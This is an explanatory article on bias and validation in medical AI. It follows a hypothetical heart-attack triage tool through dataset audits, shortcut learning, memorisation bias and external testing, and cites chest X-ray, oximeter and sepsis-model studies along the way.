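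Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the study could not show whether the models were biased. One of their objections concerns the threshold. In CheXpert, the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. A model that learns this difference will generally give younger women higher "no finding" scores, so with one threshold for everybody, it will wrongly classify more of the ill younger women as having no finding, even if all the labels are correct.

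Their other objection is that if doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, the test labels would contain the same misses. A biased model that reproduced those misses might show no gap between groups, while a fair model that detected the missed disease would appear to treat the groups differently. The triage tool's 40 hidden attacks are an example of this problem.

Later evidence supports both objections. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the original study, found that at a fixed threshold the model again underdiagnosed Black patients more often than White patients. However, AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups. The threshold seems to explain much of the gap between Black and White patients, but it doesn't explain every disparity, as AUROC was much lower in older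 patients.

The team also asked a radiologist to check 1,200 reports that labelling software had marked "No Finding". Such software takes its labels from radiologists' written reports, and it can misread a correct report. In an earlier comparison with radiologists' own labels, the software had an F1 score of only 54.3% for "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR. (The F1 score falls when the software applies a label wrongly or misses one, and a perfect score is 100%.) According to Petersen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found high levels of label error, with the highest in the oldest patients. If the original radiologist overlooked a disease on the image, checking the report won't reveal it. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) pointed out in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* that if a model does badly on elderly patients and more of the women are elderly, an apparent gap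 between the sexes may really be a gap between age groups.

The critics seem right that the study doesn't show how much disease the models missed in each group. The original team had warned that its labels might reflect doctors' biases. But whatever the cause, a hospital that used these models at that threshold would still have missed more of the recorded disease in some groups than in others. The cause matters mainly for the repair, because changing a threshold takes little time, while wrong labels have to be replaced. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues were wary of separate thresholds because thresholds set on small groups are unreliable and race has no clear boundaries. These objections are weaker for thresholds based on chest pain, which the nurse asks about anyway.

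Later work found similar gaps in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in March 2025, tested a large model trained on images and text. Its underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The doubts about thresholds and labels apply here too. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that even common conditions, such as an enlarged heart, are labelled inconsistently in the large public collections. It warns that models can score well against flawed labels and then fail in hospitals, where agreement among radiologists is the standard.

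Many developers don't look for such gaps. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, reviewed 24 studies of AI for medical images and found only three with fairness between groups as a core subject. In one of the three, a model's outlines of skin lesions matched the reference outlines more closely on light skin (a score of 0.904, where 1 is a perfect match) than on dark skin (0.744). The review is small and was not meant to be exhaustive, so three in 24 is only a rough guide to the field.

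### When the instrument is less accurate in some patients

A triage nurse might enter vital signs into the tool, including oxygen saturation. This is measured with a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models that the NHS had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units with arterial blood samples, the reference standard. They measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had inferred it from ethnicity.

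Oximeter readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. Even a small error like this can change a decision near a cut-off. NHS guidance told people to seek medical help at 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. When the true value was 92% or lower, the oximeter showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings from patients with darker skin, depending on the oximeter model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with lighter skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin. All the patients were on ventilators, so the exact rates may not apply to people at home or at a triage desk.

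The triage tool might receive a normal oxygen reading for a breathless patient with dark skin whose true level is low. Training on more such patients wouldn't fix this if their records contain only the faulty readings. An auditor checking the data would see nothing odd, because an oxygen reading of 95% is ordinary.

Auditors can check for measurement bias by listing every input, identifying the device that produced it, and looking for studies that compare the device with a better measurement in each group. Those studies must cover the range of values in which staff make decisions. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026) included few patients with a true saturation below 88% and none below 85%, so it couldn't assess the levels at which the oximeter's error might differ most between skin tones.

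### Auditing the triage tool's data

An auditor can start by comparing the patients in the data with the intended patients described in the hospital's agreement with the developer. Counting heart attacks is more useful than counting patients, since 1,000 patients without chest pain may include only 100 heart attacks. Age and sex usually have their own columns, but nausea without chest pain may appear only in a nurse's free-text note, so somebody may have to read the notes to get the count.

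Missing patient details can also limit a check of the training data. In MIMIC-CXR, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had no race or insurance data for around 100,000 X-rays, because the hospital collected these details only from patients who went to intensive care. Those X-rays came from people who had been only to the emergency department, where a triage tool works, so a check by race would have left them out.

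Next, two cardiologists could relabel a random 200 of the 900 atypical patients labelled disease-free, without seeing the original diagnosis or the tool's output. With 40 hidden attacks among the 900, they should find about nine. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 21 to 75 hidden attacks in the whole group, which puts the tool's true sensitivity between 26% and 37%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that 45% was too high.

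In this case, reviewing only the patients for whom the tool and the label disagree would save time but find none of the 40, because the tool and the doctors made the same mistake.

However, cardiologists can't review a troponin test that was never done, so they may have to record "unknown" for a patient who went home without one. This is at least more accurate than "disease-free". Linking the records to later events can fill some of these gaps. The auditor looks for patients who were admitted with a heart attack or died within, say, 30 days, including at other hospitals. If this finds 15 of the 40, the estimate of sensitivity would fall to 45/115, or 39%. That is still too high, because the other 25 survived at home without a diagnosis. Some of the later heart attacks may also have been new. Petersen and colleagues warn that routine data alone aren't enough to tell whether a difference between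 groups comes from biased labels or from real differences in disease. The surest check is to test troponin in every such patient who comes in during a limited period.

The developer should write down what the audit finds. Alderman and colleagues present the STANDING Together recommendations, which set out what the documentation of a health dataset should contain and how developers should use it. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for those who compile datasets and 11 for those who build or test tools with them. For the triage tool, some of the entries might look like this:

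| Subject | Entry for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Groups present and missing | 1,000 of 10,000 patients had no chest pain, and 100 of these had a recorded heart attack; skin tone unknown |
| Exclusions | Patients who left before seeing a doctor, or who couldn't describe their symptoms |
| Measurement | Makes of oximeter and ECG machine; oximeters may read too high in darker skin |
| Labels | Diagnosis at discharge; number of patients without a troponin test; high risk of missed attacks in patients without chest pain |
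| Fit with the intended patients | Three times as many patients without chest pain at one of the hospitals that plan to use the tool |

Alderman and colleagues want the recommendations to prompt questions, not to be used as a checklist. They also treat missing information as a limitation in its own right, so a developer who doesn't know how many patients had a troponin test should say so. A developer who won't share the data for commercial reasons can still publish a summary. The recommendations are a consensus about good practice, and nobody has yet shown that hospitals with well-documented datasets miss fewer diagnoses.

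### What each remedy costs

Relabelling should usually come first, because the other changes to the model depend on having the right diagnoses. If two cardiologists each spent 10 minutes on each of the 900 records, the work would take 300 hours in total. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* calls manual relabelling impractical on a large scale, which is fair for hundreds of thousands of X-rays but not for 900 patients. The results can be worth the time. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of skin-disease models in which further training on biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced the difference in performance between skin colours.

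Collecting more data is slow because only one in 100 patients in the developer's records had a correctly labelled atypical heart attack. Another 1,000 such cases would require about 100,000 more patients. If their doctors made mistakes at the same rate, the new records would also contain 400 heart attacks labelled as disease-free. A smaller set of patients who all had a troponin test would probably be more useful.

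Reweighting needs no new patients. The developer makes errors on atypical patients count more during training, for example nine times as much, which gives the two groups equal influence. Version A of the tool then has a weighted error total of 45 + 9 × 55 = 540 and version B has 85 + 9 × 20 = 265, so training now leads to B. Version B misses 40 more attacks among patients with chest pain and 35 fewer among the others. Wrong labels on atypical patients also count nine times as much, so reweighting before relabelling could make the model more confident in the doctors' mistakes.

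More elaborate methods may not do better. Zhang and colleagues compared nine ways of training chest X-ray models, and none improved results for the worst-off group more than simply balancing the groups. Methods that forced error rates to be equal did so by making the model worse for every group. It would make no sense for a heart-attack tool to close the gap by missing more attacks in patients with chest pain while catching no more in patients without it.

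The quickest remedy is to limit the tool's intended use to patients with chest pain, because the model doesn't have to change. But the excluded patients would lose the tool's help. In the earlier comparison with nurses, that help was a prompt diagnosis for five more of every 100 recorded atypical heart attacks. An early troponin test for everyone without chest pain could more than make up for this loss, if the hospital is willing to pay for it.

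## Testing for shortcuts and for memorised patients

Even if the training records have correct labels and include plenty of patients without chest pain, the triage tool could score patients for the wrong reasons. The records might contain a shortcut, such as a pattern left by the ECG machine, that accompanied heart attacks at the developer's hospital but has nothing to do with the heart. They might also include the patient's own data from an earlier visit when she was well, which the tool could have memorised. An audit that counts patients and corrects diagnoses would miss both problems, so the developer has to test the trained model for them.

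### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose the developer's hospital had two ECG machines, one at the triage desk and one in the resuscitation bay, where nurses took patients who worried them. The machines filtered the heart's signal slightly differently, so each left its own faint pattern in every tracing it made.

| Machine | Heart attacks | No heart attack | Share with a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
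| Resuscitation bay | 700 | 900 | 44% |
| Triage desk | 300 | 8,100 | 3.6% |

The training software compares the model's probabilities with the recorded diagnoses, changes the model's settings slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure does not distinguish a sign of disease from any other feature that lowers the error.

Log loss, a common measure of error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded diagnosis, averaged over all patients. A model that gave every patient the overall rate of 10% would have a log loss of 0.325. A model that used only the machine's pattern, giving 44% to bay patients and 3.6% to the rest, would have a log loss of 0.239, which is 26% lower, without any information about the heart. The pattern is also the same in every tracing from a given machine, whereas signs of poor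 blood flow vary from patient to patient, so the pattern may well be easier to learn.

Like other biases in the records, the shortcut is still present in the test set after a random split. If the developer holds back 2,000 of the 10,000 patients, about 140 of the 200 heart attacks among them will come from the bay machine, the same share as in the training set, so the shortcut raises the test score as well. Rotating the held-back portion doesn't help either. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) explains that bias from the way a hospital acquires its data spreads evenly over all the portions.

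The shortcut would do most harm to patients like the woman. Suppose nurses took only 20 of the 100 atypical heart attacks to the bay, because patients without chest pain worried them less. The other 80 tracings would carry the desk machine's pattern, which cuts the odds of a heart attack to a third in the developer's records. The tool would need stronger evidence from the rest of the tracing to flag these patients. Its result would also reflect the nurses' suspicions while appearing to be independent evidence.

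### Three early cases

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the NIH. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from a third. A network trained to identify the source hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images.

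Two years later, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. About 80% of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the model did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

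*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes a 2021 study of COVID-19 detectors by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee. Almost all the positive X-rays in one popular dataset came from a single source, while the negative ones came from other hospitals and periods. The models relied on image borders, annotations and the letters that mark left and right. Such shortcuts can greatly reduce accuracy on other data. In a separate experiment, Ong Ly and colleagues trained a COVID-19 detector that had an AUROC of 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.64 on the team's dataset.

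### Finding the marker and checking whether the model uses it

An auditor can look for a marker by training a separate model to predict where an image came from. For the triage tool, the auditor would take tracings from both machines, match the patients for diagnosis and age, and train a small network to tell the machines apart. Without the matching, the network could succeed just because bay patients are more ill. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-back patients suggests there is no pattern to exploit, although a more powerful network might still find one. An AUROC near 1 shows that the tool could use the machine as a clue. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes such markers in digital slides of tissue.

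To find out what the tool has learned, the auditor freezes it and tries to use its internal features (the numbers that its last layer turns into a score) to predict which machine took the image. This test can raise a false alarm because a model may encode information without using it for its prediction, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*.

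Another useful check is to calculate how well the suspected marker predicts the disease on its own. A rule that flagged everyone from the bay would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, giving an AUROC of 0.80. The triage tool's overall AUROC of 0.90 is less impressive compared with 0.80 than with the 0.5 expected from chance.

An auditor can test directly whether the tool uses a marker by swapping it. Suppose the tool flags 18 of the 20 atypical heart attacks recorded in the bay, but only 27 of the 80 recorded at the desk. The tool may be relying on the machine, or the bay patients may have had clearer signs. To find out, the auditor re-filters the 80 desk tracings to give them the bay machine's pattern, then reruns the tool. If it now flags 52 of them, 25 patients were missed because of the machine, since nothing else in the tracings changed.

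The new filter might have disturbed the tracings in some other way. As a control, the auditor can apply an equally strong but irrelevant change, which should alter hardly any flags. For an X-ray, the equivalent is to cover the hospital's marker or paste in another hospital's. The main weakness of swapping is that it tests only the features somebody thought of. (Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a score, can suggest candidates but have problems of their own.)

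### Comparing patients who share the marker

If an auditor can't edit a suspected feature out of the data, they can hold it constant by testing the model separately on patients with and without it. Muhammad Dawood and colleagues did this for cancer models in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026). The models predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images, which would be cheaper than a laboratory test.

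A University of Warwick press release from March 2026, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes an analysis of more than 8,000 samples of breast, bowel, lung and endometrial cancer. Mutations in a gene called BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that a tumour can't repair its DNA properly. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations by recognising MSI, but it will go wrong in patients who have only one of the two. Accuracy fell substantially when models were tested within groups such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers. For some tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, compared with about 75% for predictions based only on tumour grade, which pathologists already assess.

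The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions*, a trade report on the study, describes the team's ideal as a model that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's effects on the tissue. This standard is demanding, because MSI is real biology, unlike a hospital's marker, and a doctor who knew that a tumour had MSI would also think a BRAF mutation more likely. Accuracy can also be expected to fall somewhat within a subgroup, because its patients are more alike and so harder to tell apart. But a doctor who orders a BRAF test wants to know about BRAF in this patient and may already have an MSI result, so the 75% from grade alone is a better baseline than chance.

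### Breaking the correlation

A developer can also change the data so that the shortcut no longer works. Müller and Berens did this to compare methods of removing a known shortcut. In one experiment, they trained models to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They selected the training images so that 95% of those from one sex showed effusion and only 5% of those from the other did. They then tested the models on the original test images and on a set with the correlation reversed, where a model that relied on sex would fail.

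| Training method | AUROC, original test images | AUROC, correlation reversed | Accuracy of predicting sex from the effusion features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
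| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

The standard model did worse than chance on the reversed set. In rebalancing, the software shows the model the rare combinations of sex and disease more often, until sex no longer predicts the disease. Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to predict sex from the model's internal features, and adjusts the model to make that network fail. The remaining methods are forms of feature disentanglement. They divide the internal features into one part for effusion and another for sex, and add a penalty whenever the two parts are statistically dependent:

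total error = classification error + λ × dependence between the two parts

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence, and each is zero only when the parts are independent.

Rebalancing alone achieved nearly all of the improvement in AUROC, but sex could still be partly predicted from the effusion features. Adding distance correlation brought the accuracy of that prediction close to chance (50%) and lengthened training by one minute. Combining rebalancing with distance correlation gave the most consistent results across the study's three datasets. On retinal scans to which Müller and Berens had added an artificial noise pattern, the combination raised the AUROC on the reversed set from 0.74 to 0.98. The methods made less difference when the correlation in the training data was moderate.

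To rebalance the triage tool's data, the developer would count each healthy bay patient nine times and each heart attack patient from the desk two and a third times, so that heart attacks made up 8% of the patients on each machine. The developer could then compare the retrained model with the old one on the original test set and on a reversed one. If the new model did much better on the reversed set, the old one had probably relied on which machine was used.

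But the developer must already know about the shortcut and have a record of which machine made each tracing. Müller and Berens removed one known shortcut at a time, and they warn, citing DeGrave and colleagues, that a model that loses one shortcut may switch to another. For instance, a model that can no longer use the machine's filter might use the time printed on the tracing. A hospital that can record every ECG on the same kind of machine should probably do that first.

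### When the shortcut is the patient's age, sex or race

Yang and colleagues tested whether demographic shortcuts are associated with unequal errors. They varied how strongly models encoded an attribute and measured the error gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of ill patients the model misses. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four findings, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. To measure encoding, they froze each model and tested how well its internal features predicted the attribute.

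The gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise "no finding", and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect a collapsed lung.

These are correlations across models, so they don't prove that the encoding caused the gaps. The earlier objection about using one threshold for groups with different rates of disease applies here too. A model that encodes age strongly may be reproducing real differences between age groups. Some attributes also cause disease themselves. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, a 2023 preprint by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, gives sex and breast cancer as an example, and says that a model should then rely on the attribute as much as the causal effect warrants. Most hospitals also can't run the test, because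 it requires training many versions of the model.

Removing the shortcut worked well within one hospital's data. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training and a method that concentrates on the worst-off group could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar. But models with smaller gaps in "no finding" errors tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

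The improvement often failed to carry over to X-rays from other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared the gap at the original hospital with the gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of finding and attribute. In five, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. By contrast, models that ranked high on AUROC at the original hospital fairly consistently ranked high elsewhere too.

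The preprint explains this with simple arithmetic:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in errors for group 1 − change in errors for group 2

Removing the shortcut reduces only the first term on the right, the gap at the original hospital. At Stanford, a model trained there to recognise "no finding" wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at nearly the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

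A developer who can't get data from the new hospital still has to choose between models. Yang and colleagues compared ways of making this choice across 42 settings. On average, the models whose features contained the least information about the attribute had smaller gaps elsewhere than the models with the smallest gap where they were developed. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it may not hold at a particular hospital.

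### Estimating accuracy elsewhere from scrambled data

Ong Ly and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how much of a model's score depends on the equipment, without naming a suspect or having data from another hospital. The developer trains the model normally and records its AUROC. Then the developer scrambles every sample, moving the pixels of an X-ray or the time points of an ECG into random order, and trains a new model on the scrambled data. No doctor could read these samples, so a score above 0.5 presumably comes from differences in brightness, contrast or signal strength between machines. The method, called PEst, subtracts that excess:

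estimated AUROC elsewhere = normal AUROC − scrambled AUROC + 0.5

The team tried this on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients. Some of the comparisons were as follows (small discrepancies are due to rounding):

| Training data | Normal AUROC | Scrambled AUROC | Estimate | Actual AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stanford chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
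| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, ordinary test scores were too high by 0.20 and the estimates were too low by 0.04. The 0.04 figure understates how far off the estimates typically were, because those that were too high partly cancelled those that were too low. Their average error regardless of direction was about 0.05, still much smaller than 0.20. For the model trained on Stanford X-rays, however, the ordinary test score was closer to the true value than the estimate was.

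The largest error was for ECGs, which matters for a heart-attack tool. One of the two conditions in that comparison was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages. Scrambling changes the order of the voltages but not their size, so the scrambled data probably still contained real signs of disease, which the method then subtracted as bias. Consistent with this explanation, the model trained on scrambled ECGs scored 0.60 on scrambled ECGs from elsewhere, while most of the other models fell to about 0.5.

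PEst also misses shortcuts that a model recognises by their shape. Scrambling destroys a chest drain or a hospital's printed marker along with the anatomy, so a model could depend heavily on either and still get a reassuring estimate. PEst is best used as a low-effort warning before the tool is tested on another hospital's patients. Average results from that test can also hide failures in small groups.

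### Returning patients whose old records trained the model

Suppose the woman had visited the developer's hospital three years earlier with palpitations, and her normal ECG had entered the training data labelled "no heart attack". A model can partly memorise a record and its label. Because a person's records resemble one another over time, the model might then score her new ECG closer to the old label. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, call this memorisation bias.

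One study split patients' records by date and trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For any one patient, 100 models had trained on her earlier records and 100 had not. The two groups of models otherwise differed only by chance, so any consistent difference in their predictions on her later records must come from training on her earlier ones.

To test for such a difference, Knolle and colleagues used the energy distance. With u standing for the predictions of models trained on her history and v for those of the other models, it is:

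energy distance = 2 × average distance between u and v − average distance within u − average distance within v

It is zero when the two sets of predictions have the same distribution. As a check, the team also divided the 200 models at random and found no significant difference for any record.

The team found memorisation bias in all four datasets it studied: two collections of ECGs, the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, and records from an emergency department. Most changes were small, but for some records the average predicted probability of a condition changed by more than 70 percentage points. The effect generally became weaker and rarer with time, but in the larger ECG collection, which covers 1.8 million patients, some predictions were still affected more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

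The type of model made a large difference. On the emergency records, the predictions of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, changed significantly for 1,469 of 65,402 later records (2.25%), by up to 16.7 points. The share was 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. The neural network's AUROC was practically the same as the forest's (0.83), and logistic regression's was only 0.01 lower. A developer whose tool uses this kind of data could avoid most of the problem by choosing either of the other two models over a random forest.

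Knolle and colleagues then simulated clinical use. When patients returned with a condition absent from their earlier records, models trained on those records had significantly lower sensitivity than models trained without them. When patients' health had not changed, sensitivity and specificity were both higher. Most patients in a routine test have not changed, so a hospital that supplied training data may get a flattering result if it tests the tool on the same people. It should test on patients who contributed no training data.

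Nobody has yet shown that memorisation bias has harmed a patient. Knolle and colleagues describe the number of missed diagnoses in their simulation as modest. They split the records in a way that increased the number of new conditions, and they calculated changes in sensitivity only for records where they had already detected memorisation. The simulation also didn't include a doctor who might have corrected the model. The results therefore indicate the direction of the effect but not how often it would cause a missed diagnosis.

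### Protecting patients from memorisation

The team's most effective remedy was differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one patient's data can influence the model. The probability of any training result with a patient's data is at most e^ε times its probability without that data, plus a very small number δ. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. Smaller values of ε protect patients better but require more noise.

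Applying the limit to each record, as developers usually do, reduced memorisation bias but left significant changes even at ε = 1, presumably because a patient with ten similar ECGs makes ten separate contributions. When the team applied the limit to each patient instead, the bias almost disappeared. At most two later records were affected in the smaller ECG collection and none in the larger one. This held even at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is far too loose to offer meaningful protection.

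The protection lowered diagnostic accuracy. To protect whole patients, the team kept only each patient's latest training record, discarding about 70% of the ECGs. Limited computing power also forced it to use a smaller model. Knolle and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the loss of accuracy, but for now a developer would have to check that the protection doesn't make the triage tool miss more heart attacks among all patients than it stops the tool from missing among returning ones.

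The alternative is to stop using the tool on people whose records helped to train it. This is hard because hospitals remove names from training data to protect privacy, and a list of the people included would reveal private information. Excluding these people could also rule out the tool for a large part of the population. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens, and those women will return for screening for years.

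## Validating the tool on new patients and new hospitals

Swapping ECG machines and scrambling tracings can expose a fault in the triage tool, but both methods use records that the developer already holds. They can't show how many heart attacks the tool will miss at a hospital where it has never run. To find that out, somebody has to apply the finished tool to new patients and compare its flags with the reference standard. Some ways of doing this resemble real use much more closely than others:

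| Test | What is new compared with the training data | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the individual patients | Whether the model learned more than the cases themselves | Any bias that runs through the whole collection |
| Later period, same hospital | Staff habits, equipment and patients since then | Whether the tool survives ordinary change | Other hospitals |
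| Other hospitals | Patients, machines and record-keeping | How much the results vary from place to place | Whether the next hospital resembles these |
| Deploying hospital's past patients | The place where staff will use the tool | Local sensitivity, threshold and calibration | Whether live data look like the stored records |
| Silent trial | Live patients; staff don't see the output | Performance on the data the tool will really receive | What staff do with a flag |
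| Randomised trial | Staff see the output for some patients and not for others | Whether patients do better | Small groups and rare harms |

Tests further down the table tend to be slower and more expensive, so it makes sense to start at the top and stop if the tool fails. A hospital that went straight to a silent trial could spend a year learning what a test on its old records would have shown within weeks.

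Most published studies test a model only on a random split of its original data. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals and found external validation in only 3.7% of the machine-learning articles from 2010 to 2023. They searched for phrases in titles, abstracts and keywords, so they will have missed some studies, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. Products on the market vary in how well they have been tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers eye-imaging tools, reports a randomised trial of one product (LumineticsCore), but the published evidence for another (OphtAI) consists of tests on past images, without external validation.

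### How far accuracy falls at other hospitals

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, compared how AI tools that read CT and MRI scans performed where they were developed and elsewhere. The median fall in AUROC was only about 0.03, but specificity sometimes fell much further. One tool for finding neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% where it was developed, 86% elsewhere), while its specificity dropped from 94% to 70% in older patients. That test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

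The review found only six eligible studies and has some minor errors in its tables. It cites an earlier, larger review of 86 radiology algorithms, which is the better guide. In that review, 81% of the algorithms were less accurate on outside data, and nearly a quarter had their AUROC fall by at least 0.10.

Buyers cannot tell from tools' scores at the hospitals where they were developed which ones will perform much worse elsewhere. In *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022) trained four models of the same type, each on ECGs from a different hospital. Two of the hospitals were in Boston, one was in San Francisco and one was in Tokyo. The models had to recognise a weak heart, defined as one whose main chamber pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat. The team then tested each model on unseen patients from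 its own hospital and on patients from the other three. The hospitals supplied 221,846 ECGs in all.

At the hospitals where they were developed, the model from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an AUROC of 0.913 and the Tokyo model had 0.914. At other hospitals, the Boston model scored between 0.905 and 0.915, but the Tokyo model scored only between 0.849 and 0.877. With thresholds set to catch 80% of the weak hearts at the other Boston hospital, 41% of the Boston model's flags were correct, compared with 27% of the Tokyo model's. The Boston model therefore raised 1.4 false alarms for every weak heart it found, and the Tokyo model raised 2.7.

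The Boston model did as well on Tokyo's patients as on Boston's, so Tokyo's patients weren't harder to diagnose. Yagi and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest that ECG machines from different manufacturers may process the signal differently, but no hospital in the study could supply data from several manufacturers to test this. The Tokyo model was also trained on the fewest ECGs, 30,836 compared with Brigham's 75,033, which may have contributed.

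Some tools do remain accurate in external tests. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested software for the same task at four American sites. Some of the co-authors were from the ECG software company Anumana. The software's sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, according to the meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, which found similar results in other large external tests.

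### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had stated, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

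Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, although one Michigan team member said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who has ordered antibiotics doesn't need a warning about infection.

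Later tests of Epic's sepsis model elsewhere gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. TechTarget reported that a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's tools found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

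Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the four, the team set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before they met the criteria for sepsis:

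| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scale 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version had a higher AUROC than the first at every site (the first ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients). The second version seems to work best where most sepsis cases are already present when patients arrive, and less well on sepsis that begins in hospital, which is harder to predict. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

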